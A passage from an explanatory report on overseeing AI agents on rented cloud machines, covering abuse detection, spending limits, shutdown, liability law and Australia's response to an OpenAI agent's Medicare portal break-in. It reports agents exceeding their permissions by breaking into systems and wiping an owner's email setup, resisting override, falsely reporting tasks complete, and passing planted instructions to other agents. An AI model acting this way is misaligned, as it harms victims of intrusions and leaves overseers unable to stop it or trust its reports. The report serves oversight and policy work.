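OpenAI now also monitors its training runs live. Kwon told the hearing that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said this monitoring let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. One faster warning, sent while the company was under public pressure, is limited evidence that the system works.

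### The cost of false alarms

An agent that installs unfamiliar software at three in the morning, opens a tunnel and sends a burst of requests may only be repairing a website, but a rule based on how people normally work would flag it. Cloud monitoring can also miss an attack, as it did in IBM's penetration test.

When abuse is rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 agent machines, of which 100 are abusive. A detector that catches 90% of the abusive machines and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If the provider automatically suspended every flagged machine, it would cut off about 11 legitimate machines for each abusive one. A stricter setting might catch 60% and wrongly flag 0.1%, which would raise 60 correct alarms and about 100 false ones but miss 40 abusive machines.

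A wrongly suspended customer may lose unsaved work or have an online shop go offline. The provider also has to pay staff to read the appeal, which is hard to cover from a server that brings in a few dollars a month. Providers can reduce the damage by slowing a machine's outbound traffic or blocking one destination while they ask the customer for an explanation. Immediate suspension is easier to justify when a machine connects to a cryptocurrency mining pool than when its processor is busy.

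### Limits that need no detection

Some limits apply whether or not anybody has noticed a problem. The large providers' documentation shows that several of them only send a warning:

| Limit | What happens when the customer reaches it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quota on machines or GPUs | The provider refuses to start more | Machines already running, and other accounts |
| Google Cloud budget | Google sends an alert | All further spending, unless the customer has automated a response |
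| Amazon (AWS) budget | Amazon sends an alert, and can stop chosen machines if the customer has set this up | Spending since the last billing update |
| Azure spending limit | Microsoft disables the subscription's services | Ordinary pay-as-you-go subscriptions, which have no such limit |
| Blocked mail port | The connection fails | Mail sent through a web service |
| Time limit on a sandbox | The platform stops the machine | Anything the agent started elsewhere |

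A quota is the most dependable protection against an agent that keeps renting machines, because the provider checks it before each new machine starts. A budget depends on billing data that arrives late. Amazon updates the data behind its budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. At an illustrative $3 an hour each, 100 GPUs would cost $3,600 in 12 hours, possibly before any alert went out.

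Google Cloud customers can connect budget alerts to a program that switches off billing for a whole project. This stops the paid services but may also destroy data, so it suits an experiment better than a live online shop. Model companies can apply a separate cap. Anthropic, for example, refuses further API requests once a customer reaches a monthly spending limit. The agent can then no longer use the model, but any cryptocurrency miner or web server it has already started can keep running.

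Amazon and Google also block outbound connections on port 25 by default. Mail servers use this port to pass messages to each other, so the block stops a rented machine from delivering spam directly. An agent can still send mail through a commercial service on port 443, but that service can suspend the account.

### Stopping an agent

Four parties can usually stop some part of an agent's work:

| Who acts | What they can switch off | What may continue |
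|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent, its machine and its keys | Machines and accounts that the operator doesn't know about |
| Agent vendor | The agent's session and the machine supplied with it | Programs and copied keys elsewhere |
| Model developer | The agent's access to the model | The machine and every ordinary program on it |
| Hosting provider | The machine or its network connection | Machines at other hosts |

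An operator can also tell the agent to stop, but this is unreliable. Shapira and colleagues found that some of their OpenClaw agents accepted human authority in words but resisted or mishandled attempts to override them. In several tests, agents reported that a task was complete when the machine's state showed otherwise. An operator should therefore check the running processes or shut down the machine from the provider's control panel.

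A provider can switch off a machine in seconds but may take much longer to decide to do so. Amazon asks customers to answer an abuse notice within 24 hours and may restrict them if they don't. The deadline is reasonable for a customer whose website has been hacked, but a phishing page can collect many passwords in a day.

Suspending a machine usually preserves its disk, including evidence for an investigation and any scheduled jobs. Those jobs start again if the provider restores the machine without removing them. Deleting the machine removes the jobs, but it also destroys the evidence unless somebody has copied the disk first.

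Copied keys have to be cancelled separately. In Amazon's cloud, a temporary credential for a role can remain valid for up to 12 hours after it is issued, even if the machine that requested it is gone. The account's owner can block it sooner by adding a rule that rejects older sessions. Packages and accounts that an agent created on other companies' services also remain, as AISI found when later agents reused an earlier agent's accounts.

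Agents can also pass hostile instructions to other agents. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, someone who didn't own an agent planted in its memory a link to a "constitution", a document that person could keep editing. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. Shutting down the first agent would have left the second with a link to the same hostile instructions.

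### Who is responsible?

Shapira and colleagues discuss responsibility through a case in which an agent destroyed its owner's email setup after someone else asked it to keep a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message. They list five parties who might be at fault: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who hadn't set up access controls, the developers who gave the agent an unrestricted shell, and the company whose training produced a model that behaves this way. They leave the question open because the answer may differ between psychology, philosophy and law.

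The paper uses "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, so listing the agent doesn't mean it could pay for the damage. The list also omits the hosting provider, which seems fair in this case because Fly.io only supplied the machines and had no part in the request or the permissions.

Hosting contracts put most of the responsibility on the customer. Amazon's customer agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless Amazon's own breach of the agreement caused it. Its acceptable use policy bans attacks on other people's systems. Under such terms, a customer can't avoid suspension by explaining that the agent acted alone.

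A contract doesn't bind a victim who never signed it, and it reveals little about which company could best have prevented the harm. The operator chooses the task and the agent's credentials. The agent vendor chooses defaults, such as whether the agent can publish a port without approval. The model developer knows most about how the model behaves under pressure. The host usually learns of a problem last, but it can cut the connection when nobody else responds.

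### The law on break-ins and on hosts

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems also requires intent. An operator who tells an agent to break into a company is therefore in much the same position as one who uses any other hacking tool. An operator who asks for public statistics probably lacks that intent if the agent breaks in to get them. The victim might still sue for negligence, but would have to show that the operator owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions.

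A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity tests a different part of the American law. Perplexity's browser agent shopped on Amazon with its users' permission but against Amazon's wishes. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts, and an appeals court then put the order on hold. The case is about whether a user can authorise an agent that a website has banned. It won't settle who is liable when an agent breaks in without anyone's permission.

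Hosts have more protection than operators. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company isn't liable for illegal material that a customer stores as long as it doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it does. A specific complaint about a phishing page can give the host that knowledge, so ignoring the complaint puts its protection at risk. EU countries can't impose a general duty on hosts to monitor their customers. The liability protection concerns stored material, so it applies less clearly to attack traffic.

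In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of its customers' content, though it doesn't shield hosts from federal criminal charges. It also may not protect them from claims over attack traffic, because a scan isn't obviously published content. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in Twitter v. Taamneh helps hosts too, because it rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove a group that used its ordinary service. A host that knowingly keeps renting servers to an attacker would have a weaker defence.

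The EU's revised product liability rules may cover agent vendors and model developers. They treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But only private individuals can claim compensation under them, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data. A company whose servers an agent attacked would need another legal basis for a claim.

### Australia's test of these rules

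The Medicare break-in is the case in which a government has most publicly examined the question of responsibility. An internal OpenAI model had been asked to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get private data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. The attack for which OpenAI apologised was therefore on the portal, not on the institute. These are the main dates in Australian time, mostly from government emails that Information Age examined:

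| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency that runs the portal, Services Australia, sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
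| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies learn of it | 92 |

Both sides were slow, but OpenAI caused most of the delay. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it now notifies victims even with partial information. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or credentials. The agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file.

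On 24 September, Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said the company would face legal consequences. None had followed by November. The federal police had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

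HeadTopics says the break-in violated no current law, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says this is unclear. ABC's description is safer because no court has considered the case. Australia's basic federal hacking offence requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing at the time, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent or knowledge.

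The Australian government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review on 10 November and accepted all of them, but it hasn't published the review itself. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes several. Under these recommendations, the government should "consider" compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time and look at protecting companies that report promptly. It should also explore a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm after the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm."

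Such an offence would largely avoid the problem of intent, because prosecutors would examine the company's precautions rather than its intentions. Whether a company was liable would depend largely on which precautions count as reasonable. Albanese didn't directly answer whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

Compulsory reporting has wider support. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would both welcome it, and that both acknowledged they can currently choose whether to notify victims. Protecting companies that report promptly makes sense because fear of prosecution gives them a reason to keep quiet, and in this case the victim had not detected the breach itself.

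The government also plans a regulator that can impose penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the existing AI Safety Institute would test models independently. Critics doubt that the plan is strong enough. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that the companies are rich enough to absorb almost any fine, so their leaders should be criminally liable. David Shoebridge of the Greens complains that the government considers the toughest measures but never adopts them, according to Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026).

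The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. The standards would apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, so they seem to leave out a person who rents a server to run OpenClaw and a hosting provider that develops no models. The proposed offence also targets the model's developer, but it isn't clear how it would apply to the developer of an open-weight model if someone else removed the model's refusals and ran it on a rented machine.

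### Identities for agents

A victim first has to find out who sent the agent, regardless of who is legally responsible. NIST, the American standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its priorities include agent identity (which agent is acting) and authorisation (what it is allowed to do).

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper published on 5 February, is the most developed document on this, but it is still a draft and consists mostly of questions. NIST asks what information an agent's identity must contain, whether that identity should last or exist only for one task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

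The project proposed in a NIST concept paper would adapt existing login standards such as OAuth, which already lets people give an app limited access to their accounts. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes plans for logs that trace an action to the agent's identity, and from there to the person who granted its permissions. An investigator could use these logs to see whether an operator had authorised an action or an agent had obeyed a stranger. The logs would have to be kept outside the agent's machine, because an intruder with administrator rights could alter anything stored on it.

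NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a talk on the next steps for 10 November. NIST doesn't appear to have published a finished standard since. The concept paper is about agents inside organisations, whose administrators can require every agent to have an identity. But a criminal who rents a server with stablecoins has no reason to register an agent, so the owner of a website it visits would still see only an IP address.

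There is little government advice for companies that host other people's agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* tells large organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks from their own AI use and from attackers who use AI. A hosting provider could apply this advice to its own staff and systems, but the advice doesn't cover how quickly to suspend a customer's agent or which records to keep.
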